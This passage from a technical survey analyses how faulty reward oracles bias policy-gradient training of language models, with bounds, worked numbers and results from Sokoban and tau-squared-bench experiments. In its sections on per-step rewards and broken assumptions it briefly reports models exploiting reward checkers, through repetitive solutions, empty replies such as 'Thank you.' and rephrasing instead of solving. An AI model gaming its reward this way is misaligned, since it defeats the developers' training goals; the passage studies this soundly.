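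A faulty oracle also changes which states the model visits, and this adds a second component to the bias. The first component, from wrong scores in the states that training visits, is still at most Gε. We can bound the second by comparing two runs that sample the same proposals, one with a perfect oracle and one with an oracle that is wrong about at most a share ε of the actions in any state. With K proposals per step, the runs diverge at any given step with probability at most Kε, so the probability that they have diverged after t steps is at most tKε. Averaging over H steps gives a second component of at most GKε(H − 1).

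With G = 1, K = 4, H = 20 and ε = 0.001, the wrong scores contribute at most 0.001 to the bias and the change in states at most 0.076. The horizon therefore matters again, even though the method gives only immediate credit. The same problem can arise in *ProCeedRL* (2026), where a critic looks for poor steps during the episode and the system rewinds to retry them, so a false alarm changes the rest of the episode.

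### The Sokoban corruption test

Yuan and colleagues tested how much their method depends on the oracle by corrupting its scores in Sokoban. For each legal move, they swapped the rewards of 1 and 0 with a fixed probability. Illegal moves kept their reward of −1. The table shows the resulting average reward for each kind of move and the share of puzzles the trained model solved.

| Labels flipped | Move on a shortest solution | Other legal move | Illegal move | Puzzles solved |
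|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | −1 | 28.4% |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.2 | −1 | 14.6% |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.4 | −1 | 16.8% |

The untrained model solved 5.2%. Corruption thus removed more than half of the improvement, but doubling the corruption did no further harm.

The simplest explanation for the missing trend is chance. Each figure comes from one trained model that played 500 games. The two corrupted runs differ by 2.2 percentage points, and sampling noise from the games alone gives that difference a standard error of about 2.3 points. The reported spread of 3 to 4 points comes from repeated evaluations of the same model, so it leaves out variation between training runs. A second run at 20% might well have scored above the run at 40%. The drop from 28.4% to 14.6% is more than five standard errors of evaluation noise, but it also comes from only one training run per condition.

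The intact penalty for illegal moves may also have kept the two corrupted runs close together. At 40% corruption, the average gap between a move on a shortest solution and another legal move falls to 0.2, but the gap between another legal move and an illegal one rises to 1.4. The model can still learn to make legal, readable moves, which alone may be enough to solve some easy puzzles. A run that rewarded only legality would show how many, but Yuan and colleagues do not report one.

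The steering may have helped too. If the corrupted scores also determined which move was executed, then in the example where 30% of proposals are good, the executed move is good 55% of the time at 20% corruption and 38% of the time at 40% corruption. Both exceed the model's own 30%, so even a poor oracle would have led the model to somewhat better positions.

The test shows that the oracle's reliability matters and that training can still work despite many random errors. It can't confirm or refute the linear bound, because it measured solved puzzles, not gradients. It covers only two rates of corruption, so it can't show how performance varies with the error rate. It also doesn't show the effect of systematic errors.

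### An expert model as the oracle

Yuan and colleagues also tested an oracle whose errors were not artificial. They used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a model serves simulated customers by calling software tools. No search program can list the right actions for this benchmark, so they used a stronger language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, instead. DeepSeek had access to hidden information such as the evaluation criteria, and it proposed three reference actions in each situation that the trained model (Qwen3-8B) reached. The trained model earned 1 for a valid action that matched any of the three, 0 for any other valid action, and −1 for an invalid action.

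Such an oracle makes systematic errors. It rejects good actions that the expert did not propose, and the language model that compares messages can misjudge whether two messages match. Yuan and colleagues reduced these errors by training only on tasks that the expert solved in all four attempts, but they did not measure the remaining error rate.

On held-out airline tasks, the average success rate was 46.4% with the expert's per-step rewards, 34.8% with GRPO and 26.1% without training. The corresponding rates on held-out retail tasks were 55.3%, 43.4% and 41.5%. The airline difference between the expert's rewards and GRPO is eight successes in 69 attempts. In a telecom domain absent from training, the expert-trained model had the highest average success rate, but it solved 4.4% of tasks in all three attempts, against 7.0% for the untrained model.

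An approximate oracle can therefore be good enough to improve on outcome rewards. Per-step credit may not explain the whole gain, because the expert also supplied knowledge that GRPO never received. A comparison with training the model to imitate the expert would separate the two effects, but Yuan and colleagues leave that for future work.

### Per-step and outcome rewards

An outcome reward affects the update for every action, so an oracle that misjudges a share ε of episodes can bias the gradient by up to GHε over H steps. With G = 1, 20 steps and a 5% error rate, this bound is 1.0. Per-step rewards with the same error rate have the same bound if each action is credited only with its immediate reward. If each action is also credited with all later rewards, the bound is about ten times larger for 20 steps, so more frequent rewards don't guarantee a smaller bias.

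Their main advantage is lower variance. An outcome reward penalises every step of a failed solution, including the correct ones. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,000 incorrect solutions from training and found that 88% began with at least one correct step. On average, the first 34% of the steps were correct. Over many samples the unfair penalties average out if the verdicts on the final answers are right, so they slow learning but don't bias it. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) also attributes the instability of training on long tasks to gradient variance.

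Wrong verdicts on outcomes cause bias, and on long tasks each one affects many actions. *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) warns that an agent can reason correctly through a very long task and still fail because of a formatting slip or a fault in the environment. Frequent false negatives like these penalise correct steps and can make small models' training collapse. The developers therefore stopped applying the outcome reward to the whole episode after such failures.

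False positives can cause a collapse too. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with both outcome rewards and per-step scores, and doubled the weight of the scores. Training looked healthy for 360 updates. At update 361, the answer checker began to accept some long, highly repetitive solutions, and by update 365 accuracy had fallen sharply. Whether these acceptances were oracle errors depends on what the designer intended, since the checker judged only the final answer. An accepted solution gives positive credit to every token in it, so a few thousand tokens of repetition can have a large effect on one update. Giving detected repetitive solutions a reward of 0 did little to help, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed. But this was a single run with unusually heavy per-step rewards, so it doesn't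 show that false positives in the outcome check would have been enough on their own to cause the collapse.

Cheng and colleagues also found that whether training works can depend on how per-step scores are added up. They used a process reward model, a network trained to judge each step of a solution, to produce the scores. Under the usual rule, each step gets credit for the sum of all later scores. In one example, the model being trained planned for three steps and then made errors in the solution. The planning steps had high scores, so the sum made planning more likely and solving less likely. Training with this rule collapsed at update 25, as the model learned to plan without solving the problem. By update 80, its average score on five benchmarks had dropped from 39.5 before training to about 30.

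An alternative is minimum-form credit. Each step up to the worst one is credited with the lowest later score, and the steps after the worst one get no credit. An undeserved high score has no effect unless it is on the worst step, and adding more high-scoring steps brings no extra reward. With this rule, the model reached an average of 49.3, about the same as with outcome rewards alone (48.3), in roughly 30% as many updates. Adding correct answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3.

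When credit is based on the minimum, one false rejection can set the credit for every step before it, so the minimum works better with oracles that overrate steps than with oracles that underrate them. It also delayed the exploitation of the scores but did not prevent it. Around update 270, the model trained on per-step scores alone began to write empty replies or irrelevant ones such as "Thank you.", which the reward model scored highly.

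Even accurate per-step scores can misdirect training if they measure the wrong thing. *ViStep-RL* (2026) compares two reward schemes for a visual agent. The first rewards all progress so far at every step, so the agent is rewarded repeatedly for the same achievement. The second rewards only new progress, and it raised success from 22.6% to 25.8%. Under the first scheme, if the agent were wrongly credited with progress early in an episode, it would also be rewarded for that error at every later step.

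Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Progress*, recommend rewarding each step for the change in the probability of eventual success. The probability must come from a model other than the policy, because rewards based on the policy's own probability give the same expected gradient as the outcome reward. Setlur and colleagues also warn against rewarding the probability itself. A strong model can solve a problem from almost any starting point, so even a useless step leaves its chance of success high. Policies trained on such rewards learned to rephrase the question and never solved it.

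### Do per-step rewards make learning fundamentally easier?

Outcome rewards carry less information per episode than per-step rewards, but *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that they need not require far more data on long tasks when learning from a fixed set of recorded episodes. The method finds the per-step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals and trains on these estimates. The extra error shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes and grows with episode length H only as H^1.5. The paper concludes that any advantage of per-step rewards in practice probably comes from the algorithms, not from a fundamental lack of information.

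The proof requires the data to cover each action in each state that a good policy visits, but not each complete sequence of actions. Suppose the recorded policy chose between two actions at random for 20 steps, and the state is only the step number. A good policy takes any given action at most twice as often as the recorded policy did, but it may follow one particular sequence about a million times (2²⁰) as often. Jia and colleagues point out that the weaker requirement offers no benefit when a language model chooses one token at a time. The state then contains all the text so far, so covering the last state means covering the whole sequence.

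Two later papers show the limits of the result. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show that learning from totals alone adds a factor of H that no algorithm can avoid. They also show that for tasks that succeed only if every step succeeds, as in a proof, learning can require on the order of 2^H episodes if the data record only the final result. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an efficient algorithm for a learner that gathers its own data and receives outcome rewards, under a related coverage condition. But they also construct a two-step problem with a d-dimensional reward function in which learning takes exponentially many samples in d with outcome rewards and only about d² with per-step rewards.

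These theorems all concern the amount of data and assume that the recorded outcomes are correct on average. If the oracle systematically accepts a certain kind of wrong episode, the estimated per-step rewards will match its mistaken totals, no matter how many episodes are collected.

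## When does training with a biased gradient still converge, and to what?

The gradient bias at one parameter setting doesn't determine where training ends, because the true gradient changes from step to step. If the expected reward is a smooth function of the parameters, small enough steps keep increasing it as long as the bias is smaller in norm than the true gradient. Once the bias is at least as large, the expected reward can stop improving. How good the policy is at that point depends on how far the expected reward can be below its maximum when the true gradient is small.

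### The improvement inequality

Let V be the expected true reward, g its gradient, ĝ the gradient under the oracle's reward and β = ĝ − g the bias. At each step the trainer adds ηĝ to the parameters, where η is the step size. Suppose V is L-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. Then

V(θ + ηĝ) ≥ V(θ) + η g·ĝ − (Lη²/2)‖ĝ‖²

The middle term is the gain that the slope predicts, and the last term is the most that curvature can take away. Two steps turn this into a comparison of lengths:

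1. If η is at most 1/L, curvature takes away at most (η/2)‖ĝ‖².
2. Expanding ‖ĝ − g‖² gives g·ĝ = ½(‖g‖² + ‖ĝ‖² − ‖β‖²). After substitution, the two terms in ‖ĝ‖² cancel.

This leaves the improvement inequality:

V(θ + ηĝ) − V(θ) ≥ (η/2)(‖g‖² − ‖β‖²)

*On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (Ajalloeian and Stich, 2020) proves a more general version that also covers sampling noise. If the gradient estimate has variance σ², the guaranteed gain falls by Lη²σ²/2.

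*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) shows that L is at most 5/2 for a policy that answers one question and has a separate logit for each answer, when rewards lie between 0 and 1. A step size of 0.4 is therefore small enough. The earlier policy gives the right answer with probability 0.5, wrong answer A with 0.1 and wrong answer B with 0.4. Its true gradient has length 0.324, and the oracle that always accepts A adds a bias of length 0.110, so one step must raise accuracy by at least 1.9 percentage points. The step actually raises accuracy from 50% to 53.8%, compared with 54.2% for a perfect oracle. The probability of A also rises slightly, but the probability of B falls by much more.

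### Where the guarantee stops

Since the bias is at most Gε, the inequality guarantees progress while the true gradient is longer than Gε. Adding up the gains over T steps gives a bound on the average squared gradient. The total gain cannot exceed V* − V₀, the distance from the starting reward to the best possible one, so

average ‖g‖² ≤ 2(V* − V₀)/(ηT) + (Gε)² + Lησ²

ε must be at least the disagreement rate of every policy that training visits. More training steps shrink the first term, and a smaller step size or larger batches shrink the third. None of these changes affects the second term, which is the convergence floor. With η = 0.4, Gε = 0.05 and no noise, the bound on the root mean square gradient is 0.071 after 2,000 steps and falls only to 0.052 after 20,000.

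Training can get stuck exactly at the floor. Suppose a policy with one logit chooses between a right and a wrong answer, is right with probability 0.9, and trains on an oracle that accepts every answer. The oracle's gradient is zero, so the policy never changes. The true gradient is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The disagreement rate ε is 0.1 and G is 0.9, so the floor Gε is also 0.09.

Bias and variance affect convergence differently, which matters when combining gradient estimates. *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients* (2025), a paper on preference training of reasoning models, mixes two estimators and chooses the weight that minimises the squared bias plus the variance. Its convergence bound multiplies the variance by ηL, so this weight also minimises the error in the bound when ηL = 1. At ηL = 0.1, a unit of variance adds only a tenth as much to the bound as a unit of squared bias, so a mixture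 with less bias and more variance can be better.

An experiment in *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) also found that the initial step size affected how quickly the error fell but not its final level. It used policy mirror descent, a relative of the natural policy gradient, on a three-state problem with errors of up to 0.01 in the value estimates. The error always levelled off at about 0.00003, even though the initial step sizes differed by a factor of up to 100. However, the experiment drew new zero-mean errors at every update, so it doesn't test an oracle that repeats the same mistake.

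### The objective that training maximises

If an oracle's rewards don't depend on the policy's parameters, the policy gradient computed from them is the exact gradient of V̂, the expected oracle reward, even though it is biased for V, the expected true reward. Training therefore performs gradient ascent on V̂. For rewards of 0 or 1, V̂ and V differ at any policy by at most the rate at which the oracle's reward differs from the true reward under that policy.

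This gives a second bound, which doesn't involve gradients. Suppose training finds the policy with the highest V̂. Let ε₁ be the disagreement rate on the truly best policy and ε₂ the rate on the trained policy. The trained policy's true reward is then at most ε₁ + ε₂ below the best policy's, because V̂ is at most ε₁ too low for the best policy and at most ε₂ too high for the trained one. With rates of 0.02 and 0.03, the loss is at most 0.05. The rate a developer measures before training is neither of these, and ε₂ can be much larger than that rate if the policy has learned to give answers that the oracle wrongly accepts. Gradient training may also stop before it reaches the highest V̂.

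### Bias that speeds up training

The improvement inequality treats all bias as harmful because it keeps only its length. Keeping the direction gives

V(θ + ηĝ) − V(θ) ≥ η[ (1 − Lη/2)‖g‖² + (1 − Lη) g·β − (Lη/2)‖β‖² ]

If the bias points partly along the true gradient, g·β is positive, and the middle term adds to the guaranteed gain for steps shorter than 1/L. Petit and colleagues similarly point out that the sign of g·β determines whether a critic's bias can speed up or slow down convergence.

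The table shows one step on V = −θ²/2 from θ = −1, where V = −0.5, the true gradient is 1 and L is 1.

| Step size | V after a step with bias −0.5 | V with no bias | V with bias +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.281 | −0.125 | −0.031 |
| 1 | −0.125 | 0 | −0.125 |

At the smaller step size, the positive bias acts like a higher learning rate. At the larger step size, the unbiased step lands exactly on the maximum, so any bias makes the result worse. The inequality printed in Petit and colleagues' theorem overstates the benefit at this step size. With bias +0.5, it would guarantee that V is at least 0.375 after the step, but V is never positive.

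### From a short gradient to a good policy

A small gradient does not guarantee a high reward. Ajalloeian and Stich give an example in which the loss has a slope of at most 1 everywhere and the oracle adds a constant bias of 2 in the wrong direction. If training starts far enough to one side of the minimum, every step moves further away, and the loss grows without limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy's expected reward cannot fall without limit, but it can fall a long way while its gradient stays small.

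Gradient domination is a condition that rules this out. It requires the gradient to be long wherever much reward remains to be gained:

‖g‖ ≥ c(V* − V)

for some positive constant c. Where the gradient has fallen to Gε, the lost reward V* − V is then at most Gε/c, which is linear in the error rate.

Some problems satisfy the stronger Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, ‖g‖² ≥ 2μ(V* − V). The loss at the floor is then at most (Gε)²/(2μ), so halving the bias cuts the bound to a quarter. For example, suppose a controller draws a temperature from a bell curve with an adjustable mean, and its reward is minus the squared distance from 20 degrees. If a faulty sensor adds 0.4 to the reward for every degree, the gradient bias is always 0.4 and the mean settles at 20.2 degrees, for a loss of 0.2² = 0.04. Halving the bias moves the mean to 20.1 degrees and reduces the loss to 0.01.

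Softmax policies satisfy only the linear condition, which Mei and colleagues prove for a policy with a separate logit for each answer. If y* is the best answer, the gradient for its logit is π(y*)(V* − V), and the whole gradient is at least as long as any one of its components. The condition therefore holds with c = π(y*), and the loss at the floor is at most Gε/π(y*). For the policy that was right 90% of the time under an all-accepting oracle, this bound is 0.09/0.9 = 0.1, exactly the reward the policy loses.

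Mei and colleagues also show that adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading probability over many answers, gives the stronger, squared kind of condition. But the constant then depends on the probability of the policy's least likely answer, and the bonus moves the optimum away from the best policy. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) derives a similar inequality for alternatives to softmax with matching regularisers.

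### Why the constant can be very poor

The factor π(y*) makes the guarantee weak for a policy that rarely gives the right answer. Both policies in the table choose among three answers, one right and two wrong.

| | Weak policy | Strong policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Probability of each wrong answer | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| True gradient for the right answer's logit | +0.0099 | +0.0099 |
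| True gradient for each wrong answer's logit | −0.00495 | −0.00495 |
| An oracle that leaves no gradient | Rejects everything | Accepts everything |
| Disagreement rate of that oracle | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Reward lost if training stops here | 0.99 | 0.01 |

One policy is nearly perfect and the other is nearly always wrong, but their gradients are identical, and an oracle that misjudges 1% of either policy's answers can stop training. Mei and colleagues use a very similar example to prove that c must depend on the probability of the best answer.

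With exact gradients, the best answer's probability never approaches zero during training. From a uniform start over K answers, it only rises, and the loss after t steps is at most 5K²/t. This bound guarantees a loss of at most 0.01 after 50,000 steps for K = 10 and after 500 million steps for K = 1,000. The proofs rely on the true gradient, so a biased one can still drive the best answer's probability towards zero. From other starting points, even exact gradients can lower it for a time. In one example, the policy first moved towards a second-best action and needed more than 7,000 steps to leave it.

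In tasks with many states, the constant c can be even smaller. It is proportional to the best action's probability in the state where that probability is lowest, and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of states. It also shrinks if the policy rarely visits the states that an optimal policy would visit. With 100 states, a lowest probability of 0.1 and a tenfold mismatch in visits, c is 0.1/(10 × 10) = 0.001, so the loss is at most 1,000 times the remaining gradient.

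Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct a task in which this slowness is extreme, even though it has at most three actions per state and training starts from a uniform policy with exact gradients. The number of steps needed to reduce the average loss to 0.07 grows at least as fast as the number of states raised to a power that is exponential in 1/(1 − γ), the effective length of an episode. The task is a chain in which each state learns only after earlier ones have learned. A state's learning time is at least of the order of the 1.5th power of the time for the state two places before it. At that rate, if one state takes 1,000 steps, the state two places later takes about 32,000, and the state two places after that takes about 5.6 million. The natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient to account for how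 strongly each parameter affects the policy, avoids this dependence on the number of states. With the ordinary gradient, the signal stays weak for a long time, which also gives a small bias more opportunity to determine the direction of training.

### Bias that shrinks with the gradient

The floor exists only if some bias remains when the true gradient becomes short. Ajalloeian and Stich separate the two cases by assuming

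‖β‖² ≤ m‖g‖² + ζ²

The first term is a relative bias, which shrinks with the true gradient, and ζ is an absolute bias, which does not. If ζ = 0 and m is less than 1, the gradient still converges to zero. Without noise, the number of steps needed grows by a factor of at most about 1/(1 − m). If ζ is positive, the squared gradient may stop shrinking at ζ²/(1 − m), and Ajalloeian and Stich show that no better general guarantee is possible.

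Engineers sometimes introduce relative bias on purpose, for example by transmitting only the largest 10% of a gradient's components to reduce communication between computers. This gives m of at most 0.9, so training may need up to ten times as many steps but can still reach the same kind of endpoint. Random reward errors with a positive J also cause purely relative bias, because they multiply the whole gradient by J.

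Systematic errors are harder to classify because the policy changes how often they occur. With the oracle that always accepts wrong answer A, and a policy that is already right almost all the time, the bias shrinks as A becomes rarer. The bias is about 58% as long as the true gradient if A makes up half of the remaining wrong answers, and about 94% as long if A makes up 90% of them. Training removes the other wrong answers faster than A, so this ratio approaches 1 and progress becomes very slow. In contrast, a constant bias like that of the faulty temperature sensor has the same length throughout training.

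Length is also a stricter test than necessary. If an oracle triples every reward, the bias is twice as long as the true gradient, but the direction is perfect. Demidovich, Sokolov and colleagues (2023), in *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD*, compare the assumptions in earlier work and propose a weaker one based on alignment:

g·ĝ ≥ b‖g‖² − c₀

The analysis also assumes a limit on the mean squared length of the gradient estimate. For small enough steps, the floor on the squared gradient is c₀/b. The oracle that triples rewards has b = 3 and c₀ = 0, so its floor is zero, but it needs a smaller step size.

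### Results for biased policy gradients

These general results carry over to policy gradients, but most published applications concern bias that the trainer can reduce. Karimi, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Stochastic Approximation Scheme*, study a policy that learns during one endless run, so successive samples depend on each other. The algorithm gives less credit to older actions, by a factor λ per step, and this biases the gradient. After n updates the average squared gradient is at most of the order of

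(1 − λ)²Γ² + log n / ((1 − λ)√n)

where Γ depends on the task, and λ is close enough to 1 for this form to apply. Raising λ from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the floor a hundredfold but makes the second term ten times larger, so training needs about a hundred times as many updates, apart from the logarithm, to shrink that term to its former size.

The gradient can also be zero at a saddle point, where the reward still rises in some directions. Mu and Klabjan (2024) prove in *On the Second-Order Convergence of Biased Policy Gradient Algorithms* that sampling noise can carry biased policy gradients away from such points. Their methods need on the order of δ^(−6.5) updates, ignoring logarithmic factors, to reach an approximate local maximum with a gradient of at most δ, so halving δ takes about 90 times as many updates. The bias comes from cutting episodes short and from an imperfect critic, so longer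 episodes and more critic training reduce it.

Larger batches can reduce some biases, but not the bias from a faulty oracle. Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, study how to balance several rewards with a nonlinear formula, for example to promote fairness. Putting estimated averages into such a formula gives a biased gradient even when each estimate is unbiased. With B episodes per batch, the bias is of order 1/√B, or 1/B for smoother formulas.

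For linear control problems, smoothness and gradient domination may hold only in a limited region, and a biased step could move the controller outside it. *Biased Stochastic Gradient Descent under Local Geometry, with Application to Data-Driven LQR* (2026) proves that two policy gradient methods still converge to the best controller, with a probability the designer can set in advance. The bias there also comes from estimating the gradient from data, not from wrong rewards.

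### An adversary who corrupts some episodes

Zhang and colleagues study worst-case errors, chosen by an adversary who knows the task and the algorithm, watches the training, and corrupts a share ε of the episodes. For any algorithm, there is a task on which, with probability at least 1/4, it fails to find a policy within ε/(2(1 − γ)) of the best return. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that gap is 0.5, out of a maximum return of 100. The proof uses two tasks with no good policy in common. The adversary can make one look like the other by corrupting a few episodes, and more data doesn't help.

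The guarantees for actual algorithms are weaker. The table shows only how they depend on ε and omits all other factors.

| Result | Loss grows as | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for any algorithm | ε | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Natural policy gradient, corrupted rewards between 0 and 1 | ε^(1/2) | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Filtered policy gradient, corrupted rewards of any size | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.10 |
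| Variant that explores for itself, bounded corruption | ε^(1/7) | 0.52 | 0.27 |

The second and third results assume that training can start from states and actions that cover those a good policy needs. The fourth drops this assumption, but its bound grows with the square of the number of features that describe a state and action.

The omitted factors can be enormous. For a task with a finite list of states, the bound for the natural policy gradient is √(|A|κε/(1 − γ)⁵), ignoring constants and logarithms, where |A| is the number of actions and κ measures how well the starting states cover the useful ones. With four actions, perfect coverage (κ = 1), γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 20,000, far above the maximum return of 100. It falls below 100 only when fewer than about one episode in four million is corrupt. Zhang and colleagues describe the gap between their upper and lower bounds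 as an open problem.

The filtered algorithm removes suspicious episodes before it estimates the value of each action. It finds the direction in which the episodes' influence on the estimate varies most, discards some of the episodes that stand out in that direction, and repeats until the variation is small. With 1% of episodes corrupt, it did as well on six simulated robot tasks as standard training did with none corrupt. It detected large corruptions more easily than small ones, which suggests it would help little against an oracle that accepts wrong answers, because an undeserved reward of 1 looks the same as a deserved one.

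The share of corrupt episodes also differs from the error rate per step. If an oracle is independently wrong about 1% of steps, about 18% of 20-step episodes contain at least one mistake.

### Assumptions that language-model training breaks

**A constant error bound.** The floor of Gε requires a single ε that bounds the oracle's disagreement rate for every policy visited, but training can raise that rate by reinforcing the answers that the oracle misjudges. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) is designed to study such effects. It weakens an exact per-step oracle in a specific respect instead of at random, so that the damage can be attributed to that defect. *Adapt to Thrive! Adaptive Power-Mean Policy Optimization for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes the opposite assumption. It proves that its algorithm reduces the gradient until the bias dominates, and argues that the bias then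 vanishes as the rewards stabilise. This is plausible for the bias it considers, which comes from the algorithm's own adaptive objective, but a faulty oracle can keep making the same mistakes after the rewards have stabilised.

The improvement inequality requires a step of at most 1/L in the direction of ĝ. Nobody knows a useful value of L for a large language model. Developers also commonly use optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's update separately, so the step doesn't follow ĝ even when ĝ is accurate.

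The proof of gradient domination for softmax policies assumes that every answer has its own logit. A language model uses the same parameters for all answers to all questions, so an update that helps on one question can hurt on another, and the gradients can cancel while the model is still poor on both. Any particular correct solution, written out in full, also has a tiny probability. The total probability of all correct solutions is larger, but may still be small on hard questions.

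Training also depends on sampling enough correct answers. Suppose a model solves a question with probability 0.001 and the oracle wrongly accepts 1% of wrong answers at random. A group of 64 samples has about a 6% chance of containing at least one right answer and about a 47% chance of containing at least one false positive. The expected gradient still points in the right direction, but most groups with any accepted answers contain only false positives. The variance term in the bound can then matter more than the bias.

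Many training runs last only hundreds of updates. With η = 0.4 and 500 updates, the first term in the bound on the average squared gradient can be as large as 0.01, four times the squared bias in the earlier example, where Gε = 0.05. Such a run may well end before the average squared gradient reaches any floor, so its result depends more on how the errors change the direction of the early updates than on the floor.

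## Do random errors change what is learned, or only how fast?

The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is right, so random errors shrink the expected gradient but don't reverse it as long as J is positive. In the simplest theory, they therefore slow training without changing where it ends. But real training stops after a fixed number of updates, and its algorithms include normalisations and penalties that interact with the errors. In experiments, random errors have lowered accuracy by almost nothing for some models and by more than 30 percentage points for others.

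### Random errors multiply the gradient by J

Since a right answer earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, the oracle's average reward for an answer with true reward r is a + Jr. The policy-gradient identity then gives

ĝ = E[ (a + Jr) ∇log π ] = a E[ ∇log π ] + J E[ r ∇log π ] = Jg

The term with a vanishes because the score function averages zero. The gradient bias is therefore

ĝ − g = −(a + b) g

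The bias points opposite to the true gradient and is a + b times as long. If J is positive, the bias is shorter than the true gradient, so small enough steps still raise the true reward. If J is zero, the expected gradient is zero, and if J is negative, training moves towards wrong answers.

This result holds only if the error rates are the same on every question. Suppose a checker has J = 0.9 on arithmetic and J = 0.3 on geometry. Geometry then gets only a third of its proper weight relative to arithmetic, and the combined gradient can change direction.

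A trainer could restore the expected step by dividing the learning rate by J, but this would also amplify the sampling noise. In the earlier two-answer example with p = 0.5, each sample gives a gradient estimate of +0.25 or −0.25, and the average is 0.25J. The trainer needs 78 samples at J = 0.75, 300 at J = 0.5 and 9,900 at J = 0.1 to reduce the standard error to a tenth of that average.

### GRPO changes the factor

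Dr. GRPO keeps the factor J. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors alter. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that the gradient for each question then shrinks by the factor

J σ/σ̃

Here σ = √(s(1 − s)) is the standard deviation of the true rewards when a share s of the answers is right. The oracle accepts a share q = a + Js of the answers, so the standard deviation of its rewards is σ̃ = √(q(1 − q)). The formula assumes large groups. The table applies it to an oracle with a = b = 0.1, so J = 0.8.

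| Share of answers that are right | σ | σ̃ | Share of the gradient left under GRPO | Share left under Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| 99.9% | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.80 |

Reward errors keep the standard deviation from getting small, so GRPO loses most of the extra weight it gives to questions the policy nearly always solves. With this oracle, the same happens for questions the policy almost never solves.

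Under GRPO, random errors reduce the weight of very easy and very hard questions more than that of medium ones, even if a and b are the same for every question. Because a language model uses the same parameters for all questions, this reweighting changes the direction of the total gradient.

### How the share of wrong answers changes

Rad and colleagues use the factor J/σ̃ to model a whole training run. They treat each question separately and sort its possible answers into a few recurring lines of reasoning, each either right or wrong. They assume large groups and small steps, so that training follows its average path.

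In the simplest case there is one right and one wrong line of reasoning, and a single logit sets the probability w of the wrong one. The equation for w combines three facts:

1. The expected advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ̃.
2. The expected gradient for the logit is this difference times w(1 − w).
3. A small change in the logit changes w by w(1 − w) times as much.

With step size η and time t measured in updates, this gives

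dw/dt = −η (J/σ̃) [w(1 − w)]²

The sign of J determines which way w moves:

- **J > 0:** the share of wrong answers falls towards 0.
- **J = 0:** it has no systematic trend.
- **J < 0:** it rises towards 1.

If w is exactly 1, nothing changes in any of these cases. The policy never gives a right answer, so training has none to reinforce, even with a perfect oracle.

The same rule holds with several right and several wrong lines of reasoning. When J is positive, the right line with the highest initial probability gradually displaces the other right ones, while probability spreads more evenly across the remaining wrong answers. In this model, random errors don't change whether the policy learns to answer correctly or which right line it settles on.

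### How much slower is training?

Rad and colleagues summarise their result as "rate, not fate". In the first version of their paper, they wrote that training at J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as training with perfect rewards. But the accompanying formula makes the speed proportional to 1/J, which would mean that errors speed up training. The ICML version replaces that formula with a rescaling of time by ηJ/σ̃, a factor that changes as the policy improves.

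Dividing the equation with errors by the one without gives a speed ratio of Jσ/σ̃, the same factor as for the gradient. Errors therefore slow learning by a factor of 1/J only where σ and σ̃ are equal, such as when a = b and the policy is right half the time.

The difference is largest late in training. With perfect rewards, σ shrinks along with the share of wrong answers, and w falls as 4/(η²t²). An oracle with false negatives still rejects some answers when all of them are right, so σ̃ never falls to zero. The share of wrong answers then falls only as

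w ≈ √(b(1 − b)) / (ηJt)

With false positives alone, w still falls as 1/t², and the errors increase the time needed to reach a given w by a factor of only 1/√J. The table uses these late-time formulas to compare three oracles with J = 0.8.

| Oracle | Updates to reach 1% wrong | Updates to reach 0.01% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 20/η | 200/η |
| a = 0.2, b = 0 | 22/η | 224/η |
| a = 0.1, b = 0.1 | 37.5/η | 3,750/η |
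| a = 0, b = 0.2 | 50/η | 5,000/η |

If errors only slowed training by a factor of 1/J, all three would need 25/η and 250/η updates. With a = b = 0.1, the actual delay is a factor of 1.9 when the policy is wrong 1% of the time and 19 when it is wrong 0.01% of the time. The formulas ignore early training. For a policy that starts out wrong half the time, the full equation gives about 46/η updates to bring that down to 1% with these errors and 20/η without them.

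For Dr. GRPO, the claim that random errors change only the speed of learning is exact within the model. It does not divide by σ̃, so the speed is proportional to J at every w, and J = 0.5 doubles the time to reach any given accuracy compared with J = 1. Still, two runs of equal length but different J end with different accuracies unless both run long enough for accuracy to level off.

### A penalty for drift lowers the endpoint

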